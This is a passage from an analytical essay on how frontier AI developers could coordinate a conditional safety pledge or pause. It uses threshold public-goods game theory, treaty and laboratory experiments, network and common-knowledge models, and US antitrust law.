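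| Planned standards body | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Information, and payoff if it gains enforcement powers |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, each with the government | Information, and payoff through political pressure |

None of these ties exists to let one company copy another's results. Any developer can imitate its rivals without a formal partnership, because it can see their releases and published policies.

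### The shape of the network

Whether the network is sparse depends on which ties count. Five US developers both train frontier models and signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The commercial ties described above join only two of the ten possible pairs, Anthropic with Google and Anthropic with SpaceXAI. If only those ties count, the network is sparse, with Anthropic in the middle, though other companies' undisclosed contracts would probably connect some of the remaining pairs.

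If membership of the Frontier Model Forum also counts as a tie, at least seven of the ten pairs of developers are tied. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all partners of one another, and SpaceXAI is connected to them through Anthropic. In Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations, such high clustering was bad for cooperation, but this field is so small that clustering can hardly divide it into separate groups. Under their rule for forming groups, the group centred on Anthropic would contain all five developers, so every developer would meet every other in each round.

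The payoff ties that matter for a safety pledge connect even more pairs of developers. A serious accident caused by a badly tested model may harm a developer that has no contract with the company responsible. Developers can also lose customers to rivals they have never worked with. Partnerships may strengthen some of these effects, since Google owns shares in Anthropic and would lose more from an accident there than a company without shares would. But partnerships do not create a separate safety threshold for Google and its partners.

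The US government looks much more like a hub. It deals with all six signers of the accord and does more than collect promises. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. All three bills they discuss would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim considers the strongest, would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

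The government differs from the hubs in the network models, which are players that choose whether to contribute. It isn't one of the n developers, so its support doesn't add to the count of signers, but it can keep the count and change what each company gains from signing. Mikkelsen and Bach acknowledge that their model has no reputation and no outside forcing. They expect models that add these features to behave in related ways, but that is hard to assume for a regulator that can stop a release. If one body holds every company to the same terms, the companies form a single group around it, which is closer to one count for the whole field than to separate counts in many neighbourhoods.

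Auditors could become a second hub, but the accord doesn't make them one. Each company hires its own, so the six companies could end up with six unconnected auditors. The planned standards body might connect them by certifying them all to the same standard, but it may not exist until early 2027, after the deadline for hiring them.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, signed the White House accord, or is among the three companies planning the standards body. A network of US partnerships would therefore show Alibaba and DeepSeek with no links, even though their payoffs are connected to everyone else's. A US slowdown would give them time to catch up, and a dangerous release by either could harm people anywhere.

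Their absence therefore matters most because it affects the choice of n. A pledge among the five US developers can meet its own threshold even though the public benefit depends on seven companies. Adding Alibaba and DeepSeek to n would fix the count but require agreement from companies that share no forum with the US developers. The network simulations model a different obstacle to a pledge, because their players are all connected, directly or through others, and differ only in whom they meet.

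In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the industry does. If that reading is right, agreement from Google and Amazon, Anthropic's closest commercial partners, would not be enough for it to slow down.

### Safety measures that are local

The second premise fits some safety measures, such as two companies testing each other's models, much better than it fits a pledge. Suppose each company spends c on access and staff and gains r from the flaws the other finds, but neither will continue unless the other does. This is a two-player threshold game in which both must contribute. At a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2, taking part is worthwhile for a company that thinks its partner is more than 20% likely to do so. In a unanimous pledge among six developers, a company would have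 to think each of the other five was more than about 72% likely to take part. The two companies can get most of the benefit without Meta or any other developer.

Protecting a model from theft is also partly local. A developer may store a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, with several cloud companies. A thief needs only one careless host, so the developer and its hosts form a group in which everyone must contribute. If each host independently has a 90% chance of keeping the weights safe, the chance that three hosts all do so is only about 73%, so having fewer partners is safer. The group isn't completely separate from the field, because a stolen model could harm people with no connection to the companies.

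Sharing reports of attacks through the Frontier Model Forum is a less clear case. The benefit goes mainly to members, and it might appear only once enough of them report. But the forum is one group of six with one count, so it resembles a small k-of-n pledge more than a set of overlapping neighbourhoods.

In Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations, a player makes one choice per round and applies it in all its groups. Companies need not do this, even in mutual testing. A developer could exchange tests with one rival and refuse another, and a failed exchange with Google would not oblige OpenAI to end one with Anthropic.

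The model fits better if a developer has a single policy on outside access. Mikkelsen and Bach justify their approach by noting that people may apply what they learn in one group to their decisions in another. A company that opened its models to a rival and got little in return might close them to all its partners, and those partners could then draw the same lesson about outside testing. Failure could then spread through overlapping partnerships, even though every exchange had its own threshold and most were working. Their simulations don't cover groups of two, so they can't show how likely this is, but among kinds of safety cooperation, their result about partner structure most plausibly applies to exchanges of access like these.

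## A pledge that binds only when enough have signed

In the threshold game described so far, a developer that signs bears the cost c even if too few others join. If the pledge instead binds only once k developers have signed, signers bear no cost when it fails. Some fundraisers similarly promise to return donors' money if a campaign misses its target.

A clause that makes the pledge binding only when enough developers have signed removes the tipping point that made chance losses of cooperation permanent in Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations. This works only if signers lose nothing when too few others sign. Antitrust law makes that doubtful for a pledge to slow AI development.

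### When signing pays

These are the payoffs for six developers and a pledge that needs four, with r = 1 and c = 0.2 as before.

| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

Only the first row has changed. Without the clause, signing a pledge that failed cost a developer 0.2.

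If exactly k−1 others sign, a developer's signature brings the pledge into force and earns it r − c. If k or more others sign, the pledge comes into force anyway and the extra signature costs c. In every other case, signing makes no difference. So a developer that cares about its expected payoff signs when

P(exactly k−1 others sign) · (r − c) > P(at least k others sign) · c

Equivalently, a developer should sign if, given that at least k − 1 others have signed, the chance that its signature is needed is greater than α.

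When each of the others signs with probability x, the two sides are equal if

8x³(1−x)² = 0.2 · [5x⁴(1−x) + x⁵]

Dividing by x³ gives 8.8x² − 17x + 8 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.81. Without the clause, the mixed state was at 0.80, so the clause barely moves it. At least four developers sign about 91% of the time in both versions, and the average payoff rises only from 0.74 to 0.76. Free riding remains, because a developer that expects four others to sign still does better by staying out.

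If the pledge binds only when all six developers sign, nobody can free ride, and a developer does at least as well by signing as by staying out, whatever the others do.

### The tipping point disappears

The clause matters much more when few developers are signing. If each of the others signs with probability 0.2, signing lowers a developer's expected payoff by about 0.15 without the clause and raises it by about 0.04 with the clause. With the clause, signing raises the expected payoff at every x between 0 and 0.81, so under the replicator dynamics used earlier, x rises to 0.81 from any lower starting point except zero.

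Universal refusal is still an equilibrium, but only a weak one. A lone signer gains nothing and loses nothing. The same is true when one or two developers have signed, but once three have, each of the others would gain 0.8 by joining. (If k were 1, a lone signer would bring the pledge into force, so universal refusal would not be an equilibrium at all.)

The clause also helps when signing is expensive.

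| α | Stable signing rate without the clause | Chance that at least four sign | Stable signing rate with the clause | Chance that at least four sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 97% | 0.88 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 91% | 0.81 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 76% | 0.75 | 82% |
| 0.4 | None | 0% | 0.68 | 70% |
| 0.5 | None | 0% | 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.8 | None | 0% | 0.31 | 8% |

Without a clause that makes the pledge bind only when enough have signed, cooperation collapses at a critical ratio of about 0.35. Adding the clause makes the chance of success decline gradually instead, and some signing continues at any α below 1.

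This removes the way partner structure seems to have lowered cooperation in Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations. With a binding clause, bad luck can still reduce contributions, but the payoffs push them back up. This conclusion is calculated from the payoffs. The simulations did not test it, because their contributors paid whether or not their group succeeded.

One of the calculation's three limits is speed. When almost nobody signs, a signature is rarely pivotal, so the signing rate rises very slowly. At the learning rate Mikkelsen and Bach used, a large well-mixed population playing this game would need roughly 43,000 rounds to get from a signing rate of 5% to 50%, and more than four million to get there from 1%. A population starting at 1% would therefore look stuck in a run of 100,000 rounds.

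Local groups can also still put contributors at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of players in a line, where each group of three needed two contributors, the block of contributors tended to grow under pairwise comparison only if α was below 0.33. If contributors have to give only in groups that succeed, that limit rises to 0.5. Above 0.5, the block still shrinks, although a well-mixed population would keep some contributors.

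The third applies to six developers who share one pledge and copy whoever earns most. They still abandon a pledge that is in force. When the pledge fails, everyone earns zero, so no one has a higher earner to copy. The clause therefore can't rebuild support among developers that only imitate. It helps developers that work out what their own signature would change.

### Refunds in theory

The best-known theoretical result on refunds comes from Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*. Neighbours each decide how much to give towards a streetlight. If the gifts cover the cost, the light is built, and if not, everyone gets their money back. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the neighbours will build the light whenever it is worth more to them than it costs. The result holds if nobody uses a strategy when another would do at least as well in every case and better in some, and if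 everyone's choice remains the best one even when the others occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. If both give nothing, neither wants to change, because neither would pay the whole cost alone. But neither has reason to offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that the light will need more than 0.4 from them, and that a smaller offer would be refunded and achieve nothing. This reasoning rules out the outcome in which the light goes unfunded.

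In the four-of-six pledge, the possibility of mistakes also gives each developer a reason to sign when all the others intend to refuse. If each of the other five signs by mistake 1% of the time, exactly three of them signing is about 200 times as likely as four or more, so signing is the better choice. However, its expected advantage is only about eight millionths of r, and even a small loss from signing a pledge that fails would probably outweigh it.

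Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. They call this a very strong assumption, though they show that small amounts of uncertainty would do little harm with a single light. When the good comes in several amounts, such as one light or two, a single round of gifts may have no efficient equilibrium, because a donor can cut a gift sharply and lose only the second light. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by raising the money in rounds, one light at a time. A pledge about the pace of AI development could work similarly, with a separate threshold for each further degree of restraint.

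In *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, Croson and Marks (2000) combined a meta-analysis with a new experiment and found that people contribute more when the good is worth more relative to what they give up. This is further evidence that α matters, with or without a refund.

### Minimum participation in treaties and experiments

Treaties offer the closest real equivalent of a pledge that binds only when enough developers have signed. Many come into force only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Almost all environmental treaties have such a rule, according to earlier research cited in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012). Models of treaties without a minimum usually predict that only a few countries will join.

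Countries that hope to free ride may still accept a minimum. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled treaty-making as a three-stage game in which the countries choose the minimum themselves. They found that the countries adopt a minimum that binds, and that some but not all of them sign. One reason to adopt a minimum is that even a country that expects to stay out benefits when more of the others join.

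Gerber and colleagues tested minimum participation rules on 196 students in Hamburg, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and every token a student contributed paid 0.4 to each member of the group. Before contributing, students could join an institution that forced its members to contribute everything, but only if enough of them joined. If too few joined, the institution did not form, and joining cost nothing.

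| Rule | Rounds in which an institution formed | With all four members | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| All four, then at least three if that fails | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

How often institutions formed did not differ significantly between the rules, but contributions were significantly lower under the three-of-four rule than under the other two. Gerber and colleagues conclude that weakening the requirement does not improve outcomes. Their payoffs were unusually unfavorable to a partial threshold, though. A student gained 4 tokens by joining when exactly two others joined, but lost 12 by joining when all three others did. In the six-developer pledge, a developer gains 0.8 by signing when its signature is needed and loses only 0.2 by signing when it is not.

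The unanimity result is also a reason for caution about the theory. A selfish student could never lose by joining under that rule, yet the institution failed to form 43% of the time. That failure rate is what we would expect if each student independently joined about 87% of the time. At the same rate of joining, six developers would fail to reach unanimity about 57% of the time.

Unanimity worked better in McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund's *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2011). Groups of six voted on a minimum coalition size before each participant decided whether to join. In half of the groups, every contribution added to the benefit, so full membership was best. These groups formed coalitions in 85% of rounds, and when they chose a minimum of six, they reached it 95% of the time. Participants could see one another's decisions in real time, which probably helped.

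In the other groups, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so three members were enough. This is much closer to a k-of-n pledge with k below n, and coalitions formed in only 47.5% of rounds. Groups chose a minimum of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but reached it in only 28 of them. In most of the failures, someone whose membership was needed deliberately refused to join. In the version with equal payoffs, the person who refused gave up 3.5 points to stop three free riders from gaining 13.5 each. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. The experiment involved only twelve groups, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the number of blocked coalitions is hard to explain if people care only about their own earnings.

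A developer might refuse for a similar reason, or because a free-riding rival would take its customers. Either reason would make signing less attractive than the formula predicts when k is below n. That doesn't make unanimity the right choice for AI developers, because a single developer that is certain to refuse would defeat a unanimous pledge, and the laboratory groups had no such member.

The Montreal Protocol, which limits substances that damage the ozone layer, used a rule between these extremes. As McEvoy and colleagues describe it, the treaty came into force once it had been ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 consumption of those substances. Requiring both conditions meant that neither 11 small consumers nor a few large ones could bring the treaty into force by themselves.

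A similar rule could help where developers differ in size. Suppose six developers hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the computing power used to train frontier models. If a pledge needs four signers with two-thirds of the total, it cannot take effect without the largest developer, because the other five hold only 60%. This prevents the largest developer from free riding but lets it veto the pledge. The Montreal rule relied on consumption in a past year, which countries could no longer change. Shares of computing power shift quickly and companies keep many details private, so developers would have to agree on a date for measuring the shares and on who would measure them.

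### What a failed pledge costs

The analysis so far assumes that developers lose nothing by signing a pledge that fails. If they lose anything, a lone signer would do better to refuse, so universal refusal becomes stable again and the tipping point returns. For the four-of-six pledge at α = 0.2, the tipping point's position depends on the size of that loss.

| Cost of signing a failed pledge, as a share of c | Tipping point |
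|---|---|
| None | None |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 100%, as with no binding clause | 0.37 |
| 200% | 0.49 |

An imperfect clause is therefore still useful. If it removes 90% of the loss, the pledge needs much less initial support. But if signing exposes a developer to a legal risk twice as large as the cost of complying, the pledge is harder to start than in the original game.

One drawback of such a pledge is that it reveals intentions even if it fails. A developer that signs has told its investors, staff and rivals that it would accept a slowdown, and it cannot take that back. Everyone also learns that others refused. In the experiment by Gerber and colleagues, groups that had just failed to get all four members to join were less likely to form an institution under the three-of-four rule than groups that started with that rule. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the students read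 the first failure as a sign that someone meant to free ride. Another explanation is that only the less cooperative groups reached the second attempt.

Developers could reduce this drawback by giving their signatures to a trusted third party, which would publish the names only if at least k developers signed. If too few signed, rivals would learn that the pledge had failed but not who had supported it.

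Verification is a bigger problem, because counting signatures protects a developer only if signatures are good evidence of compliance. The calculations assume that signers do what they promised, and the institution in the Hamburg experiment forced its members to contribute. Suppose instead that exactly four developers sign, and that each of the other three complies with probability 0.9. A developer that keeps its promise then has about a 73% chance of getting the benefit, and its expected payoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. In the remaining 27% of cases, it contributes and gets nothing, which is the loss the binding clause was supposed to prevent.

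Anthropic recognised this in the June essay that offered a conditional pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company wanted each developer to be able to confirm that the others had actually stopped. It also wanted a pause to specify what would trigger it, what would lift it and who would judge disputes. If developers pay to build such a system before they know whether k will sign, they lose that money when the pledge fails. A delay between the last signature and the start of the pause would let them postpone most of the expense.

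### Why a binding pause may be unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this group.

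Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause could belong there too, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The six developers' testing pledge carries some of the same risk, since the developers would agree not to release untested models.

A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no dealings with the companies. Even so, a company could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damages if it lost.

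To make a pause hold, developers need firm commitments, notice of dangerous results, verification and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these terms are also evidence that an agreement exists and of what it requires. A binding clause adds to that evidence by recording that each company will hold back only if its rivals do. A vague statement would be legally safer but would give developers much less reason to trust one another.

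It is unclear whether a pledge that never came into force would count as an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual on criminal cases, which says of price fixing, bid rigging and dividing markets that "the agreement itself is what constitutes the offense" and that prosecutors need not show that anyone acted on it. If a pledge needed four companies and only three signed, those three could argue that they had never agreed to anything, but a court might not accept this.

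Companies that coordinate can face a lawsuit and its legal costs before they have signed a pledge or agreed to a specific slowdown. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four developers endorsed pacing, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. Hetzscholdt (2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a Substack post. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief had already said publicly that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The filing is not evidence that the companies broke the law.

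### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends heavily on how developers arrange the pause. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too. They resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

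| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, if each company really decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | In between |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from complying with it |

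A k-of-n pledge to pause is closest to the second version. The third looks safer because the developers don't sign a contract with one another. An independent auditor applying objective tests would also strengthen the case for applying the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so a court might see the contracts as a single arrangement between competitors. Companies hiring auditors under the White House accord don't create such an arrangement, because each company chooses its own auditor.

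It can be hard to tell whether a company is acting alone or as part of an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing might count as a decision by one company. Assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, which makes it easier to find an agreement.

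### Narrower agreements and legal protection

Most safety cooperation carries less legal risk than a pause. Felstead thinks that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research would probably survive a legal challenge. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. A k-of-n pledge that admits outside evaluators but doesn't promise to delay a release would therefore be easier to defend than a pledge to slow development.

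The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection. It directs courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss for companies that notify the government. Bodies that set technical standards get similar treatment, which might help the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses tied to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review.

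Developers could also request a business review, in which they describe a planned pledge to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. This suits a binding clause because they could ask before anyone signed. But a favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

The companies have asked for much more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that they want protection from smaller competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned their sincerity in September, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,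 call the request a ruse and want a different structure for safety talks. The suspicion is reasonable because an exemption broad enough to allow a real pause might also protect a cartel.

According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a narrower bill in July that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. It would not cover an agreement to slow down.

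New guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker than legislation. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in 2026 opened a public inquiry into replacing them. On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way. In mid-November, the Chamber was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection, which suggests that the agencies had not settled the question. Until they do, each developer's lawyers have to estimate the legal risk of signing a pledge that fails, and cautious ones may put it well above zero.

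## What developers know about who else will sign

Lawyers who estimate the risk of signing a pledge that may fail have to judge what other companies will do. The players in Mikkelsen and Bach's simulations make no such judgement and only follow whatever has worked better, as the argument's third premise assumes developers do. A few companies with lawyers and strategists are more likely to ask who else will sign and whether their own signature would decide if the pledge takes effect.

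This makes the simulations a poorer guide to developers, but who deals with whom could still matter by limiting what each developer knows. A developer that deals closely with two rivals may know what those two intend but have little idea about the rest. Research on this problem suggests that links often determine whether a group acts. However, clustered links, which did the most harm in the simulations, often help when the problem is limited information.

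### Knowing that the others know

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Good Authority's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* dates this definition to 1969 and credits it to the philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell. Shared knowledge stops after some number of these steps. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) point out that doubt at the next step can still make coordination fail, however many steps there are.

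Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, modelled how such doubts depend on who talks to whom. Each person has a threshold, the total number of participants, including themselves, needed to make taking part worthwhile. People know the thresholds of those they talk to, but nobody else's, and take part only if they are certain that enough others will. When more than one outcome is possible, Chwe assumes the one with the most participation, so failures in the model come from missing information.

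Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, would each sign a pledge if at least three of the four signed, but none knows whether the others are willing. If they communicate in a square, A and C each talk with both B and D. Each developer then knows of three willing signers, including itself, which is enough. Yet nobody signs, because A reasons as follows.

1. B and D are willing, but C might not be.
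2. If C is unwilling, B knows of only two willing developers, A and itself, because B does not talk with D. B then stays out.
3. D stays out for the same reason.
4. A therefore cannot be certain that anyone will join it, so it stays out too.

The other three reason in the same way. If A talks with C instead of D, then A, B and C all talk with one another, and D talks only with C. A, B and C have common knowledge that all three are willing, so they sign. D knows nothing about A or B and stays out.

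| Who talks with whom | Number of links | Developers who sign |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | None |
| Triangle, with D linked to C | 4 | Three |
| Everyone with everyone | 6 | All four |

The square and the triangle arrangement have the same number of links, so the difference comes from clustering. In Mikkelsen and Bach's account, overlapping partners make a population behave like a smaller one, which exposes it to bad luck. Chwe's account is that the overlap lets each developer check what its partners know about one another. Kuhlman, Korkmaz and colleagues stress in *Theoretical and Computational Characterizations of Interaction Mechanisms on Facebook Dynamics* that common-knowledge models differ fundamentally from models in which behaviour spreads from person to person.

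### How much certainty a developer needs

Chwe's requirement of certainty is strict. Suppose that A thinks C is willing with probability q, and that each developer in the square signs if both its partners are willing. If C is willing, all four sign. If not, A signs alone. With r = 1 and c = 0.2, A expects to gain 0.8q − 0.2(1−q), which is positive if q is above 0.2. So the pledge fails in the square only if developers are very pessimistic or would lose much more than 0.2 from a failed signature. If signing alone exposed A to a legal loss of 4, for example, A would have to be more than 83% sure that C was willing.

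A binding clause that works eliminates this loss. A willing developer can then sign regardless of what it believes about C, so the missing link makes no difference. Information ties therefore matter most for pledges that have no such clause, or have one that leaves signers exposed to lawsuits.

Chwe's model also leaves out free riding. Its participants always want to join once enough others have, as in a stag hunt. But if three signers are enough and a fourth adds nothing, D would rather stay out when it knows that three others will sign. Better information can get such a pledge to three signatures, but it also discourages a fourth.

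The square's failure may also be temporary. In a second version of the model, people pass on what they have heard, so information travels one link per period. When everyone has the same threshold, a person acts in period t if they belong to a large enough set of people who are all within t links of one another. Everyone in the square then signs in the second period.

With six developers, the best network depends on the threshold. If three must sign, developers in two separate groups of three sign in the first period, while those in a ring of six sign in the second. If four must sign, developers in the ring sign in the third period and those in the separate groups never do. Chwe found a similar pattern in larger simulated networks, where close-knit links worked better at low thresholds and scattered links worked better at high ones. Clustering helps a pledge only if a cluster can supply k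 signers or has links to others who can.

### A core that everyone hears from

Developers may also differ in how many signers they require. Suppose six developers have thresholds of 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two with a threshold of 2 can reassure each other and sign, and the rest follow one at a time. If the thresholds are instead 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6, no group smaller than six is willing to sign, so all six have to agree together. A chain of messages that works for the first list fails completely for the second, despite the small difference between them.

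De Jaegher (2009), in *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game*, found that a core–periphery network works whatever the thresholds are. In this version of the game, each player has a small chance of being unavailable, and messages reveal who is available. The core has as many members as the highest threshold requires, and they all talk with one another. Everyone else hears from each core member. Any player can be in the core, because even the most cautious player can count on enough others.

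If no developer needs more than four signers, six developers split into a core of four and a periphery of two need 20 one-way messages, compared with 30 if everyone talks to everyone. De Jaegher likens the core to a committee that reaches a consensus and then announces it.

The drawback is that everyone becomes as cautious as the most cautious player, and one lost message within the core can stop everyone from signing. If each message gets through 98% of the time, all twelve messages within a core of four get through only about 78% of the time. A chain that starts with two willing developers depends on fewer messages at the start.

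Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could form such a core, since they already meet in the Frontier Model Forum. They have agreed to share information there about threats and vulnerabilities, but telling one another when they would slow down carries more legal risk.

### What people do when they see only some of the others

Chwe's and De Jaegher's players tell one another whether they are willing. *Network architecture, salience and coordination* (Choi, Gale and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people instead watch what others do, in a game where players can gain by free riding. Three players, A, B and C, each had one token. If at least two of them contributed, all three received a benefit worth two tokens. If only one did, that player lost the token. The players had three periods to contribute and could not take a contribution back.

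In total, 420 students at Princeton and Berkeley played 25 rounds each. They kept the same network position throughout but had new partners every round. The seven networks differed only in who could see whose earlier decisions, and all players knew the structure of their network.

| Who sees whom | At least two contribute | Exactly two contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 52% | 40% |
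| A and B see each other | 59% | 44% |
| B and C each see A | 64% | 46% |
| A sees B | 66% | 46% |
| A sees B, and B sees C | 70% | 57% |
| Everyone sees everyone | 70% | 51% |
| A sees B and C | 76% | 68% |

Every network with links did significantly better than the one without. In theory, a single link is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which nobody contributes. If A sees B contribute early, A knows that its own token will complete the good. B can anticipate this, so contributing is worthwhile for B too.

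But more links did not always help. The most successful network had two, and its advantage came from giving the players different roles. A could wait to see what B and C did, then contribute if one more contribution was needed. Among players in A's position who had not contributed before the last period, 89% contributed in that period if exactly one of the others had, compared with 7% if neither had and 4% if both had. These students were responding to whether their contribution was pivotal. If they had been following the majority, they would have contributed most often after seeing two contributions.

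Players in matching positions had more trouble coordinating. B and C in this network each hoped the other would go first, and in 118 of 575 games neither had contributed by the end of the second period. Only four of those 118 games succeeded. When all players could see each other, nobody had an obvious reason to go first, and 30% of games failed.

The differences between networks are tentative because Choi and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare overall success rates, and the results for full visibility come from a single session with 33 Berkeley students. In at least one other network, Berkeley students coordinated less well than Princeton students.

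The network without links also bears on the third premise. A token bought a benefit worth two, so α was 0.5, the critical ratio for three players who need two contributors. Under the replicator dynamics, any fall in contributions at that ratio would continue to zero. But more than half of the groups succeeded, and Choi and colleagues report very similar findings for the last 15 rounds. Twenty-five rounds may be too few to reveal a slow decline, but the students did not quickly stop contributing.

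### When dense or clustered ties help

Simulations of seven self-interested players suggest another reason why links help. The players decide in random order, and each sees only what its neighbours have already decided. Three must contribute for the group to succeed, at a cost of one-third of the benefit. Each player assumes anyone it has no information about contributes with probability 0.5. Across 230 simulated connected networks, success rose with the number of links. For a given number of links, it fell when some players had many more links than others.

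Seeing others refuse can make a player contribute. The first player to decide estimates a 23% chance that exactly two of the other six will contribute, which would make its own contribution pivotal. It doesn't contribute, because contributing is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 33%. A player that has seen two refusals estimates a 38% chance of being pivotal, so it contributes. A player with one link can never see two refusals, so it never contributes.

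Too many refusals have the opposite effect. After four, the chance falls to 25% and the player gives up. In a sample of the networks, players with links to all six others contributed less often than those with links to three, four or five. These players don't consider that contributing might encourage others who see it, though Choi's students often seemed to count on that.

*Homophily, networks, and critical mass* (Centola, 2013) combines local ties with a benefit that everyone shares, which resembles a pledge more than separate local groups do. At first, none of 1,000 simulated people contributes, because a lone contributor would lose more than they gained. A coalition can raise the benefit enough to make contributing worthwhile for its members, but they can recruit only from their 24 direct contacts, and the coalition acts only if every member agrees. Once it acts, the whole population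 can see the result, and others join.

When neighbours placed a similar value on the benefit, coalitions that needed eight people succeeded more than 80% of the time in a clustered network and almost never in one with random links. When neighbours' values were unrelated, coalitions of four or more failed on every network. Clustering hardly mattered for coalitions of two, and random links helped slightly if neighbours' values were unrelated, because each person had to find only one partner.

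In Centola's model, the benefit rises along an S-shaped curve, so eight people out of 1,000 can start collective action. Under a step rule, a coalition smaller than k achieves nothing. If a pledge needs four of six developers, the first coalition would have to include two-thirds of the field. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning a standards body together, but they would need one more developer to reach four.

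### Registers, ceremonies and intermediaries

If all signatures are public, developers can see who has signed without relying on their partners. But they can't tell from the signatures what the remaining developers are waiting for. In September 2026, for example, the heads of four developers publicly supported pacing without saying how many rivals would have to join them.

A register could instead list the conditions under which each developer would sign. Suppose there are six developers. One would sign if at least two signed in total, counting itself, two would sign if at least three did, one if at least four did, and one only if all six did. The sixth refuses. None of them would go first, so a list of signatures alone could stay empty, but the conditions show that four can sign together.

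Publishing the threshold itself also helps. In two experiments with 4,111 people in total, *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game* found that people were more likely to contribute when the threshold was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately. This was partly because they were more certain about how many others would contribute.

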